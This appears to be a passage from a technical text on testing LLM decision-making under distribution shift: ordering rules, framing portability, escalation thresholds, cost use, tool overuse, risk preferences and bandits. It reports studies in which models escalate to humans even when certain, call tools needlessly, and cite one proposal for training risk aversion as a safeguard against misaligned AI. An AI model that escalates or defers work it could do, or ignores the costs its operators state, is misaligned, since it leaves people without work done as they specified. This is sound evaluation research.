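Reasoning may not reduce bias much. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that, across 30 test items, reasoning models from four families were no less biased than similar models that did not reason. Signed scores were negative on average for every model, so answers tended to move against the usual human biases, though anchoring was an exception.

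A model can also write an ordering program instead of choosing each order itself. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) examines a program by GPT-5.6 Sol that works in this way:

order = the smaller of a fixed cap and (*T* − *m* − γ√*v*), or zero if the second quantity is negative.

Here *T* is a target stock level, *m* and *v* are estimates of the mean and variance of the stock that will remain when the order arrives, and γ is a setting. If γ is negative, the program orders more when future stock is less certain. A tester can read this rule and calculate the order it gives for any problem, so nobody has to infer it from errors.

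### Predicting unfamiliar choices from familiar ones

When a model does choose each order itself, the tester can go beyond the sign of the drift and predict individual decisions:

1. Choose a simple form for the rule, such as order = *a* + *b* × best order, and fit it to the model's ID choices.
2. Use the fitted rule to predict the model's choices on part of the OOD set.
3. Fit a second rule of the same form to the rest of the OOD choices, and use it to predict the same part.
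4. Compare the two sets of predictions with what the model did.

If the ID rule predicts OOD choices as well as the OOD rule does, there is no sign that the model's rule changed. If it predicts them much worse, the model's behaviour changed in some way. If both rules predict them badly, the model's choices are noisy or the rules have the wrong form.

In step 1, the ID problems must include several critical ratios, because orders at only one ratio can't show how the model responds when the ratio changes.

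The averages from Liu and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. For GPT-4, the line through the two uniform-demand averages is 172 + 0.048 × best order. It fits those two points perfectly because any two points lie on a line. The test is whether it predicts orders for normal (bell-shaped) and lognormal (right-skewed) demand, which the researchers also tried:

| Demand and margin | Best order | GPT-4: predicted | GPT-4: actual | GPT-4o: predicted | GPT-4o: actual |
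|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, high | 184 | 180 | 181 | 174 | 170 |
| Normal, low | 117 | 177 | 176 | 171 | 158 |
| Lognormal, high | 165 | 180 | 168 | 173 | 166 |
| Lognormal, low | 135 | 178 | 164 | 172 | 139 |

GPT-4's nearly fixed order carries over almost exactly to normally distributed demand. The anchoring rule predicts its orders there much less accurately. If GPT-4 started at 150 and moved 43% of the way to the best order, as its high-margin result with uniform demand suggests, it would have ordered 165 at high margin and 136 at low margin.

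The fixed order also explains why GPT-4's high-margin bias shrank from −43 with uniform demand to −3 with normal demand. The best order had moved close to the quantity that GPT-4 would have ordered anyway, so the smaller bias does not show that the model handles normal demand well.

The predictions fail for lognormal demand, especially for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues treat this as an important exception to the usual pattern, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer ordered too little at the high margin. However, the prompt gave only the approximate mean, the range and the fact that demand was skewed to the right. The models could not have calculated the best order from that. The best orders of 165 and 135 are also close to the mean, so a model that always ordered about 165 would have looked excellent at the high margin. (GPT-4o's figure of 139 is doubtful too, because the study's adjustment scores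 imply about 148.)

Drift doesn't measure how well a rule fitted on the ID set predicts orders on the OOD set. The invented model above has a drift of −27, yet a rule fitted at ratios of 0.25 and 0.40 perfectly predicts its orders at 0.75 and 0.90. Drift can also be zero when the model's rule changes. Suppose that half the problems in each set have a ratio of 0.25 and half have 0.75. On the ID set, the model moves 40% of the way from the mean, so its errors of +45 and −45 average zero. On the OOD set, it orders 150 whatever the margin, and its errors of +75 and −75 also average zero.

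When the OOD set contains new numbers, predictions can fail even if the model's rule hasn't changed. For example, if the invented model never ordered more than 190, a straight line fitted at lower ratios would wrongly predict an order of 198 at a ratio of 0.90, because the line is too simple to capture the model's rule. Changing only the wording avoids this problem, since both sets can then contain the same numbers.

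### Does the rule survive new wording?

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) ran this kind of test on seven economic problems in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. They wrote 40 framings of each problem, all describing the payoffs in the same way, and varied the amounts at stake. For each model, they fitted a linear rule to choices in some framings and used it to predict choices in another. They then compared this rule with one fitted directly to choices in that other framing.

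The researchers measured the gap with *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 to 1. Each fitted rule gives a set of pairs, each pairing a predicted choice with the model's actual choice. If the distance is 0.35, the two rules' average scores can differ by at most 0.35 under any method that scores each pair between 0 and 1.

The average distance was 0.349 across Gemma-3-12B, GPT-4.1-nano and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It varied greatly between problems:

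| Problem | What the model decides | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Which gamble to take | 0.05 |
| Beauty contest | Which number to pick, given what others are likely to pick | about 0.20 |
| Two-by-two games | Which of two moves to make, given a table of payoffs | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pot | 0.46 |
| Ultimatum | How to split money when the other player can reject the offer | 0.48 |
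| Dictator | How much money to give away | 0.53 |
| Trust | How much to entrust to another player | 0.53 |

Rules for the lottery carried over well, but rules for the social problems did not. Words such as "employee" or "partner" may suggest norms of fairness to a model even when they don't change the payoffs.

Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. It cut the distance by 80% in the two-by-two games but raised it by 21% in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the researchers tested on three of the less social problems, had distances of 0.05 to 0.13.

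A distance of 0.5 is an upper limit on differences in scores, so it does not mean that half of the decisions changed. Two rules can be far apart by this measure even if their predictions differ only slightly. In the same study, adding the framing to the payoffs as a predictor raised the share of variation in choices explained by only 7.6 percentage points on average without step-by-step reasoning, and by 3.4 points with it. This suggests that the framings' average effect on choices was modest, although they clearly mattered.

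Dong and colleagues also prove that if each problem has a unique best policy, a model that always follows it must behave the same way in every framing. A model whose behaviour changes between framings is therefore making a mistake in at least one of them. But a model that behaves consistently can still be wrong, because it can apply the same bad rule in every framing, as the invented vendor does.

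An earlier study appears at first to have found the opposite. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on two gambling tasks and a card-sorting task. They also tried 15 to 19 variants of each task, with different temperatures, payoffs, settings and assigned roles, and report that the patterns of decisions stayed qualitatively the same.

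The two results are mostly compatible. The earlier study checked the variants only with GPT-4o, which the later study did not test. The earlier study's tasks are also more like the lottery, where the later study found little change, than like the social problems.

The standard for stability also differed. If new wording led the invented vendor to move 20% of the way from the mean instead of 40%, its errors would keep the same direction at every ratio, and we could fairly call the pattern qualitatively unchanged. But its order at a ratio of 0.90 would fall from 198 to 174, so a rule fitted on the old wording would predict it badly.

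A stable pattern can also come from a shortcut that suits the task. In one of the gambling tasks, a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and the player bets a share of the current score on a colour. To maximise the expected score, a player should bet the maximum of 95% on the more common colour, whatever the odds. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% at all odds and scored almost as well as the best strategy would.

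They might have understood that the odds don't affect the best bet, or they might have ignored the odds when choosing how much to bet. A tester could find out by changing the goal to making the score grow as fast as possible in the long run. The best bet would then be 20% of the score with six boxes of one colour and four of the other, and 80% with nine and one.

### Testing for reliance on a few cues

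Fitting a rule can also show which facts a model uses. In stock ordering, one can keep the best order fixed and change the mean demand, which the model may rely on too much. With demand from 0 to 300 and a ratio of 0.50, the best order is 150. Changing the range to 0 to 600 and the ratio to 0.25 keeps the best order at 150 but doubles the mean to 300. A vendor who calculates the best order would still order 150, while one who starts at the mean and moves 40% of the way to the best order would raise the order from 150 to 240.

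Investment advice is harder to test because clients' circumstances rarely imply a single best portfolio. But a good adviser should consider more than one fact about the client. Frontier models tend to base the mix of investments they recommend largely on the client's stated tolerance for risk, and other relevant facts contribute little. Reducing such a decision to a few dominant inputs is called *heuristic collapse*. Letting the models search the web reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

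A tester can look for heuristic collapse by fitting a simple model to the recommendations and seeing which facts predict them. The client descriptions should vary each fact independently, because if the clients who tolerate risk are also the young ones, the tester can't tell from the fitted model whether age matters. Changing one fact at a time gives more direct evidence. For example, a client who needs the money next year should usually get different advice from one who needs it in 30 years, even if both say they are comfortable with risk.

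Medical scoring systems allow a stricter test because the right answer is certain. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used 15 of them to test whether models can identify when they have enough information. One system estimates the risk of stroke and counts 2 points or more as high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the missing facts can't change the conclusion. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have anywhere from 1 to 4 points, so the conclusion depends on the missing facts.

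Models saw two cases and had to pick the one with enough information. The researchers then added a relevant fact to one of the cases without changing the right answer. Models became more likely to pick the case with the extra fact, even when it still lacked enough information. Watanabe and colleagues call this *factor coverage bias*.

| Model | Error rate before the addition | Relevant fact added to the right case | Relevant fact added to the wrong case |
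|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 34% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5, maximum reasoning | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Opus 4.5, no reasoning | 43% | 36% | 53% |
| Opus 4.5, high reasoning | 13% | 4% | 23% |

The researchers also added *irrelevant* text of the same length. When models answered without reasoning, this made them less likely to pick the longer case, so length alone can't explain why adding relevant facts made them more likely to pick it.

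Reasoning removed most of the bias in GPT-5.5, and the small gap that remained could be chance. Reasoning also made Opus 4.5 much more accurate, but its error rates for the two placements of the extra fact still differed by 19 percentage points, compared with 17 without reasoning. A tester who averaged these two rates would have missed the gap, because the average with reasoning was 14%, hardly more than before the fact was added.

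Forcing the model to choose between two cases may exaggerate the bias. Watanabe and colleagues chose this format partly because direct comparisons tend to amplify superficial cues, so a model that judges one patient at a time might rely less on the number of facts.

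## Acting, holding back and asking for help under new costs

Many decisions offer only two or three actions, such as handling a case or passing it to a person. For these decisions, the easiest thing to change between the ID and OOD sets is the cost of a mistake, because the same case can appear in both sets with different costs. If the model goes wrong when the costs change, it may have misjudged its chance of being right, or it may have judged that chance correctly but ignored the costs. These faults need different remedies, so a good test measures them separately.

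### The escalation rule

The loan desk's rule for referrals applies to any choice of this kind. If escalating to a human costs 1, an error costs *R* and the model has probability *p* of being right, it should escalate when

(1 − *p*) × *R* > 1, or equivalently *p* < 1 − 1/*R*.

The threshold is 50% when *R* = 2, 75% when *R* = 4 and 90% when *R* = 10. Escalation is never worthwhile on yes/no questions if *R* is 2 or less, because a guess is right at least half the time.

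The rule assumes the human is always right. If the human is wrong in a share *h* of cases, the expected penalty for escalating is 1 + *hR* and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/*R* − *h*. With *R* = 10 and a human who is wrong 5% of the time, the model should escalate only when its confidence is below 85%.

Now take an invented model whose probability of being right ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1 across cases. It knows this probability in each case, and escalates whenever it is below 0.8, whatever the costs. It therefore escalates 60% of the time. Counting escalation as the action gives these results:

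| Set | Best threshold | Best escalation rate | Model's rate | Signed bias | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, *R* = 4 | 0.75 | 50% | 60% | +10 points | 0.01 |
| OOD, *R* = 10 | 0.90 | 80% | 60% | −20 points | 0.10 |

The drift is −30 points, entirely because the model ignores the costs. From *R* = 4 to *R* = 10, the bias only doubles in size, but the regret (in units of one escalation) rises tenfold. At *R* = 4, the model escalates cases it would have got right 75–80% of the time, where acting would have cost slightly less on average. At *R* = 10, it acts on cases where its chance of being right is 80–90%, which costs 1.5 on average, when escalating would have cost 1.

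Other models could also escalate 60% of the time at *R* = 4 and then behave differently at *R* = 10:

| Rule | Rate at *R* = 10 | OOD bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate below 0.8 whatever the costs | 60% | −20 | −30 |
| Raise the threshold by a third of the necessary amount, from 0.80 to 0.85 | 70% | −10 | −20 |
| Use the best threshold, but underestimate the chance of being right by 5 points | 90% | +10 | 0 |

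The model in the last row uses the costs perfectly but still escalates too often because its probability estimates are wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a model that overestimates its chance of being right behaves as if its threshold were lower by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the error in either direction. A tester therefore can't tell from the escalation rate alone whether the model's estimates or its threshold are wrong.

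### Eight models and their thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got around this by telling the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They used records of hotel bookings, loan applications, Wikipedia comments and film ratings. Each prompt described a case and added a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The language model first predicted the outcome, then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

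The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies, and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. They call this the model's implicit threshold:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
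| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. (Some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a single number is only a rough summary.)

None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts stated no costs. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as an escalation, and Llama 4 Maverick as if an error cost about 12 times as much. Either ratio could suit some employer, but an employer who switched models without stating the costs would get very different decisions about when to escalate.

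To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found the stated accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on comments. The method assumes that removing the hint changes a model's estimate but not its threshold, so it is less direct than asking for a probability.

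The researchers also tested whether stating the costs helps. They told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and measured how often each made the best choice for *R* = 4:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

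The rows without costs serve only as a comparison. Qwen made almost no use of the costs unless it could reason about them first.

### A perfect score on a held-out task

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written-out reasoning. Each training example has the same steps: taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the error rate, multiplying it by *R*, and escalating if the result is above 1. They trained the model on bookings, loans and comments, with six values of *R* from 2 to 50, and held out the film task.

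The fine-tuned model made the best choice on 100% of the film cases. It also scored 100% on the three familiar tasks, except on bookings, where it scored 98.3% with one wording of the costs. The researchers conclude that it had learned a general procedure instead of memorising decisions for each dataset.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the test is narrow. The film prompts contain the same kind of hint and require the same calculation, so a model that finds the percentage and *R* can ignore the films. All six values of *R* in the test also appeared in training. The result therefore shows that the rule carries over to a new subject, but not that it carries over to new costs or to a problem that needs a different formula. A good follow-up would be to make the human reviewer fallible. If *R* = 10 and the prompt says that the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, a model that repeats the trained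 calculation will escalate cases with an accuracy between 85% and 90%, when it should act on them.

The researchers ran one harder test, removing the hint from the booking and loan prompts. The score fell to about 84%. The model kept to its template, making up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then doing the arithmetic correctly.

A model could achieve most of that 84% without using any details of the case. If it used a fixed accuracy estimate of 80%, it would act when *R* is 2 or 4 and escalate when *R* is 8 or more. That would usually be right when *R* is 2, where the threshold is 50%, and when *R* is 8 or more, where the threshold is at least 87.5%. The details of the case matter most at *R* = 4, where the fine-tuned model was right only 48–68% of the time.

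### Separating beliefs from decisions

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. Their models had to estimate the probability themselves and find the costs in several kinds of description. The study covers six small models: Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B, and Qwen3.5 2B, 4B and 9B.

Each problem asks the model to act or hold back when an event may or may not happen. Acting when the event doesn't happen is a false positive, with cost *c*<sub>FP</sub>. Holding back when it does happen is a false negative, with cost *c*<sub>FN</sub>. If the event has probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>FP</sub> on average and holding back costs *p* × *c*<sub>FN</sub>. The model should therefore act when

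*p* ≥ *c*<sub>FP</sub> / (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>).

In one case, a student may drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The threshold is 100/1,100, so the university should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

The researchers wrote ten cases from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which put the threshold at 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% or 90.9%. They also used eight framings, which fall into four classes:

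| Payoff class | Framings | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention, insurance | Whether to pay a certain cost to avoid a possible loss |
| Hedge | Betting, trading | Whether to take a stake or contract that offsets the event |
| Sure or contingent payoff | Contingency, holdout | Whether to take a certain payment or one that depends on the event |
| Abstract ratio | Loss ratio, utility ratio | Whether to act, given only the relative costs of errors or rewards for correct actions |

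Every version of a problem has the same threshold, but no prompt states it. Running each prompt twice gives 16,000 decisions per model and prompting style.

Before showing a model any costs, the researchers asked it for the probability of the event five times and took the average. Then they started a new conversation with the same evidence and the costs, and asked for both a probability and an action. This allows two separate measures:

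- *Belief distortion error* is the average absolute difference between the probability the model reports with its decision and its earlier average.
- *Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of decisions that are not the best action for the probability reported in the same answer.

Suppose two models both estimate from the student's record that the chance of dropping out is 15%. Once they are given the costs, both hold back, although at 15% they should offer support. One now reports 5%. Holding back makes sense at that probability, so this model has distorted its belief by 10 points but made no decision error. The other still reports 15%, so its error is in the decision. A test that checked only the final action would give both models the same score.

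Both measures compare the model with itself, so a model could give very inaccurate probabilities and still score perfectly. Neither measure shows direction, so a tester interested in bias should also record whether the costs push the model's probabilities up or down, and whether it errs more often by acting or by holding back.

### The noise floor

Belief distortion error will be above zero even if the costs have no effect, because the models sample their answers with some randomness. Let σ<sub>C</sub> be the standard deviation of a single probability reported with a decision, and σ<sub>A</sub> that of a single probability reported from the evidence alone. The average of five evidence-only probabilities has a variance of σ<sub>A</sub>²/5. If the costs have no effect, the difference between the probability reported with a decision and this average has a mean of zero and a variance of σ<sub>C</sub>²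 + σ<sub>A</sub>²/5.

As with the size of the bias, noise alone gives an average absolute value of about 0.8 standard deviations (exactly √(2/π) for a bell curve). Sampling noise would therefore produce an error of

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ<sub>C</sub>² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/5).

If both standard deviations are 5 percentage points, the floor is 4.4 points, and a measured distortion of 4.4 points is no evidence that the costs affected the model's beliefs. For larger errors, the researchers report

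excess = √(error² − floor²),

or zero if the error is below the floor. They subtract squares because the noise is independent of any real distortion. A measured error of 10 points would give an excess of 9. Yamin and colleagues describe the floor as a reference point, since subtracting it does not recover the true distortion exactly.

The researchers estimated the standard deviations by rerunning some of the prompts. Setting the temperature to zero would also have removed the noise from these open models, but users of commercial models often can't control or even see the temperature.

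### New subjects and new payoffs

With short answers and no fine-tuning, all six models contradicted their own reported probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. The costs also shifted these probabilities, with an excess distortion of 16–24 points.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models in two styles. *Direct* training used answers containing only a probability and an action, while the other style used written-out reasoning that ended with the payoff calculation. Both styles used the best action given the model's own earlier estimate as the target, regardless of the actual outcome, so the training taught models to choose actions that fit their estimates, not to forecast better.

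The researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training altogether. They also trained separate versions of each model with different pairs of framings held out. Some pairs, such as betting and trading, made up a whole payoff class. Other pairs left a framing similar to each held-out one in the training data, so a model tested on betting had already seen trading.

Direct training reduced both kinds of error in every group of test problems, but the two skills carried over differently:

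| What was new in the test | Decision error after direct training | Belief distortion after direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Within 3 points of familiar subjects for five models, and lower for the sixth | Two to three times as high as on familiar subjects |
| Framing | Higher than on familiar framings, reaching 16–43% for unseen payoff classes | At most 2 points higher than on familiar framings |

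This pattern makes sense because the payoff calculation stays the same when the subject is new, and only the evidence the model has to judge changes. A new framing keeps the evidence the same but changes how the model has to work out the costs. Training on a related framing helped every model, which suggests that what they learned was partly tied to particular ways of describing payoffs.

Training on written-out reasoning gave the lowest decision errors overall. After this training, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar framings. But before any fine-tuning, the same three models had error rates of only 5–8% when prompted to reason step by step. On unseen payoff classes, the fine-tuned versions of Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than the original models did with the step-by-step prompt. Holding out only subjects,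 as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, would not have revealed this.

### When a cost is missing

The model that made up an accuracy when the hint disappeared should have detected that information was missing. Yamin and colleagues tested a similar ability by removing one or both costs from half of their problems. They replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the intervention takes, so that the prompt's length would not reveal the omission. The model had to report which costs were missing, if any, and make a decision only when it had both.

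With short answers and no fine-tuning, the models identified the right condition in 11–43% of cases. Half of the problems were complete, so a model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%. After direct training, the smallest Gemma model reached 85% and the others 93% or more.

But models trained on this task still misapplied the costs in 12–27% of the complete problems. Yamin and colleagues got better results by splitting the work between two fine-tuned models. The first checked whether a problem was missing anything and passed complete problems to the second, which had trained only on complete problems. For five of the six models, the pair got 88–99% of all problems entirely right.

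### Stating new costs to larger models

Larger models can also fail to use costs. In the quiz experiment described earlier, in which models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much better the models would do with a good decision rule. They kept each model's answers and stated confidence, but had a simple program decide whether to submit each answer. These are average scores on a very hard set of questions, with penalties of 10 or more and the scores scaled by the size of the penalty:

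| Model | Model decides whether to answer | Program decides, using the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Declining every question would score 0, so GPT-5-nano's losses came almost entirely from failing to act on its own confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have lost heavily even with the right decision rule, because it was often confident and wrong. A model's stated confidence may differ from whatever drives its decisions, so some apparent decision errors could be errors in reporting confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

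A newer model is also overconfident. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna multiple-choice questions about legal rulings, including some with no correct option. The model chose an option in 60% of those, and its stated confidence in these choices averaged 91%. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence reduced the number of wrong choices, but finding a cutoff that works requires questions with known answers.

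Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer costs from models' decisions. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. A model might defer because it is very unsure or because it assigns a low cost to deferring, so the researchers also asked for probabilities. They then calculated which costs would best explain each model's choices.

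When the prompt stated new costs, the costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, were also unreliable. Asking a model what costs it was using did not help much. The costs that GPT-5 with high reasoning described matched 58% of its decisions, compared with 75% for the costs inferred from its behaviour.

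Adding a model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt also changed its decisions and made it less likely to defer. Measuring beliefs during a decision task may therefore alter the decisions, so testers should at least measure them in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar problems.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that reward training with a fixed penalty for errors gives a model only one trade-off, so a new penalty generally requires retraining or a different model. One possible solution is to vary the penalty during training and state it in the prompt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tried this on maths problems with penalties from 0 to 10. As the penalty rose, the rate at which the model declined to answer rose by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty. The model responded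 to the penalty but not nearly enough, like the invented model that raises its threshold by a third of the necessary amount.

### An offset towards calling tools

Calling a software tool is another kind of action, and models often do it when they shouldn't. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool in about 20% of cases where none of the available tools was relevant.

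Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, looked for the cause inside six models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On the When2Call benchmark, these models called a tool in 92–99% of the cases that needed one, but refrained in only 2–42% of the cases that didn't. For example, a model would try to play a song when the user hadn't said which one.

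The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. They found features that were more active before the model called a tool, and others that were more active before it asked for missing information. Let *m* be the average activity of the calling features minus that of the asking features. Shi and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's decisions:

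P(call) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*m* + β<sub>0</sub>))

β<sub>0</sub> was positive in all six models, so their fitted chance of calling a tool when *m* = 0 was above 50%. For Qwen3.5-4B, it was 89%. If only the balance between the features mattered, β<sub>0</sub> would be zero and the chance would be 50%. In signal detection theory, a positive β<sub>0</sub> looks like a low response criterion for calling tools.

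The choice of zero is the weak point, because equal activity in the two groups of features need not mean equal evidence for calling and asking. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder with other settings, the figure for Qwen3.5-4B ranged from 74% to 94%. The offset was towards calling in 34 of 36 settings across the six models, so its direction is much better established than its size.

Shi and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity by the amount that should cancel the offset, a technique known as *steering*. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

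| Version | Called a tool when it should | Refrained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96% | 38% |
| Steered | 92% | 55% |
| Prompted to ask if details are missing | 68% | 79% |

Steering gained 17 points on one kind of case and lost 5 on the other, while the prompt made the model far too reluctant to make calls. However, steering had almost no effect on Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B less accurate overall. The experiment shows that these features influence the decision in some models. It is weaker evidence that a built-in offset causes the unnecessary calls, because any push against calling would tend to improve results on one kind of case and worsen them on the other.

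The offset seems to carry over to a different benchmark. The researchers applied the same features and steering to 100 problems from ACEBench, and the offset appeared in all four Qwen and Ministral models. On cases that needed no tool call, steering raised these models' average accuracy from 58.5% to 71.5%, while accuracy on cases that needed a call fell by only 1.5 points. The two Gemma models called a tool on nearly every problem, which left too few other decisions to estimate an offset.

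Qwen3.5-4B already had the offset before it was trained as an assistant. Letting it reason first raised its accuracy on cases that needed no tool call from 36% to 59%, but did not remove the offset. Reasoning seems to have made missing information easier for the model to detect, without making it less likely to call a tool on the same evidence. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise concludes that models mostly detect when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

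Most models used a tool too rarely on FLIPACT, the test about humidifiers and similar devices, so these findings don't show a general bias towards acting.

### Risk preferences trained on lotteries

So far, the best action has been the one with the lowest expected cost. A bank might want a more cautious assistant, and could try to train it on lotteries, where a cautious person's choice is easy to calculate.

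Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on choices between two lotteries. The models had to imitate choices generated by a formula for a particular attitude to risk, with some randomness. Putting up to 40 examples in the prompt did not get the models to do this, but fine-tuning did. When the target attitude was moderately cautious, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 92% of new choices between two lotteries and 78% of choices among four.

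Much of that drop comes from randomness in the target's choices. Even someone who knew the formula would predict only 94% of the two-lottery choices and 86% of the four-lottery ones. The model's shortfall from those limits grew from 2 points to 8.

The researchers gave the fine-tuned models a questionnaire about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. Models trained to have different attitudes to risk gave clearly different answers about money, but differed relatively little in the other four areas. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose, since a bank that wants cautious lending does not need an assistant that is also cautious about recreational risks. The questionnaire measures what a model says about risk, which may not match what it does.

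Another kind of shift keeps the subject the same but raises the stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) want models to be cautious about resources as a safeguard, because a misaligned but cautious AI would tend to prefer low-risk strategies. They trained small open models on low-stakes gambles and tested them on astronomically large ones. The share of safe choices rose from 2% to about 65% with supervised fine-tuning, and to 46% with a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Caution carried over to amounts far beyond the training data, but the models still took the gamble in at least a third of cases.

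Recent frontier models start with different attitudes to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a smaller amount for certain. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, close to the expected value of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave the same valuation whichever option came first. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and changing the order of the options shifted its valuation by about 1 token.

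Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the newer models are more consistent because they calculate expected values more often. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model behaves as an agent. A model that values the gamble at exactly 10 tokens could still approve too many loans if it overestimates the borrowers' chances of repaying or doesn't look up what a default would cost.

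## Exploring and stopping under new rewards and longer horizons

Most of the decisions discussed so far are independent of each other. For example, whether an assistant refers one applicant doesn't affect what it can find out about the next. In a series of decisions, each choice can also determine what the model learns, so a model that settles too early on a good option may never discover a better one.

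### Greedy choice and upper confidence bounds

The standard problem of this kind is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. The player sees only the chosen arm's reward and tries to maximise the total over a number of pulls. That number is called the *horizon*. Bandit researchers measure regret against someone who knew the best arm from the start, so even the best strategy has some regret.

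A *greedy* player always pulls the arm with the highest average so far. An *upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) player adds a bonus for uncertainty and pulls the arm with the highest score:

score = *Q* + *C* × √(ln *t* / *N*)

Here *Q* is the arm's average reward so far, *N* is how often the player has pulled it, *t* is the number of the coming pull and *C* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose arm A really pays 0.5 on average and arm B pays 0.8. The player has tried each once. A paid 0.6 and B, through bad luck, paid 0.4. With *C* = 0.5, the next three pulls are:

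| Pull | Score of A | Score of B | UCB pulls | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 0.60 + 0.52 = 1.12 | 0.40 + 0.52 = 0.92 | A | 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.55 + 0.42 = 0.97 | 0.40 + 0.59 = 0.99 | B | 0.9 |
| 5th | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00 | 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10 | B | |

A greedy player would also pull A the first time, but would then pull it again, because 0.55 is more than 0.40. It would return to B only if A's average fell below 0.40, which may never happen.

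### How a model's own choices change the test

By the 5th pull, the two players face different situations in the same bandit. The UCB player has two results from each arm and sees B ahead, while the greedy player has three from A and one from B. So even if a tester matches the starting problems in the ID and OOD sets perfectly, the later situations can differ, because they depend partly on the model's earlier choices.

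This is a particular problem for models that learn by imitation, because their training examples come from the teacher's runs. If a student copies UCB 99% of the time, it has a 61% chance of matching UCB on all of its first 50 choices, but only a 5% chance of matching it on all of its first 300. A single pull that differs from UCB's does little harm in a bandit, but over a long run the student may reach histories unlike any the teacher produced.

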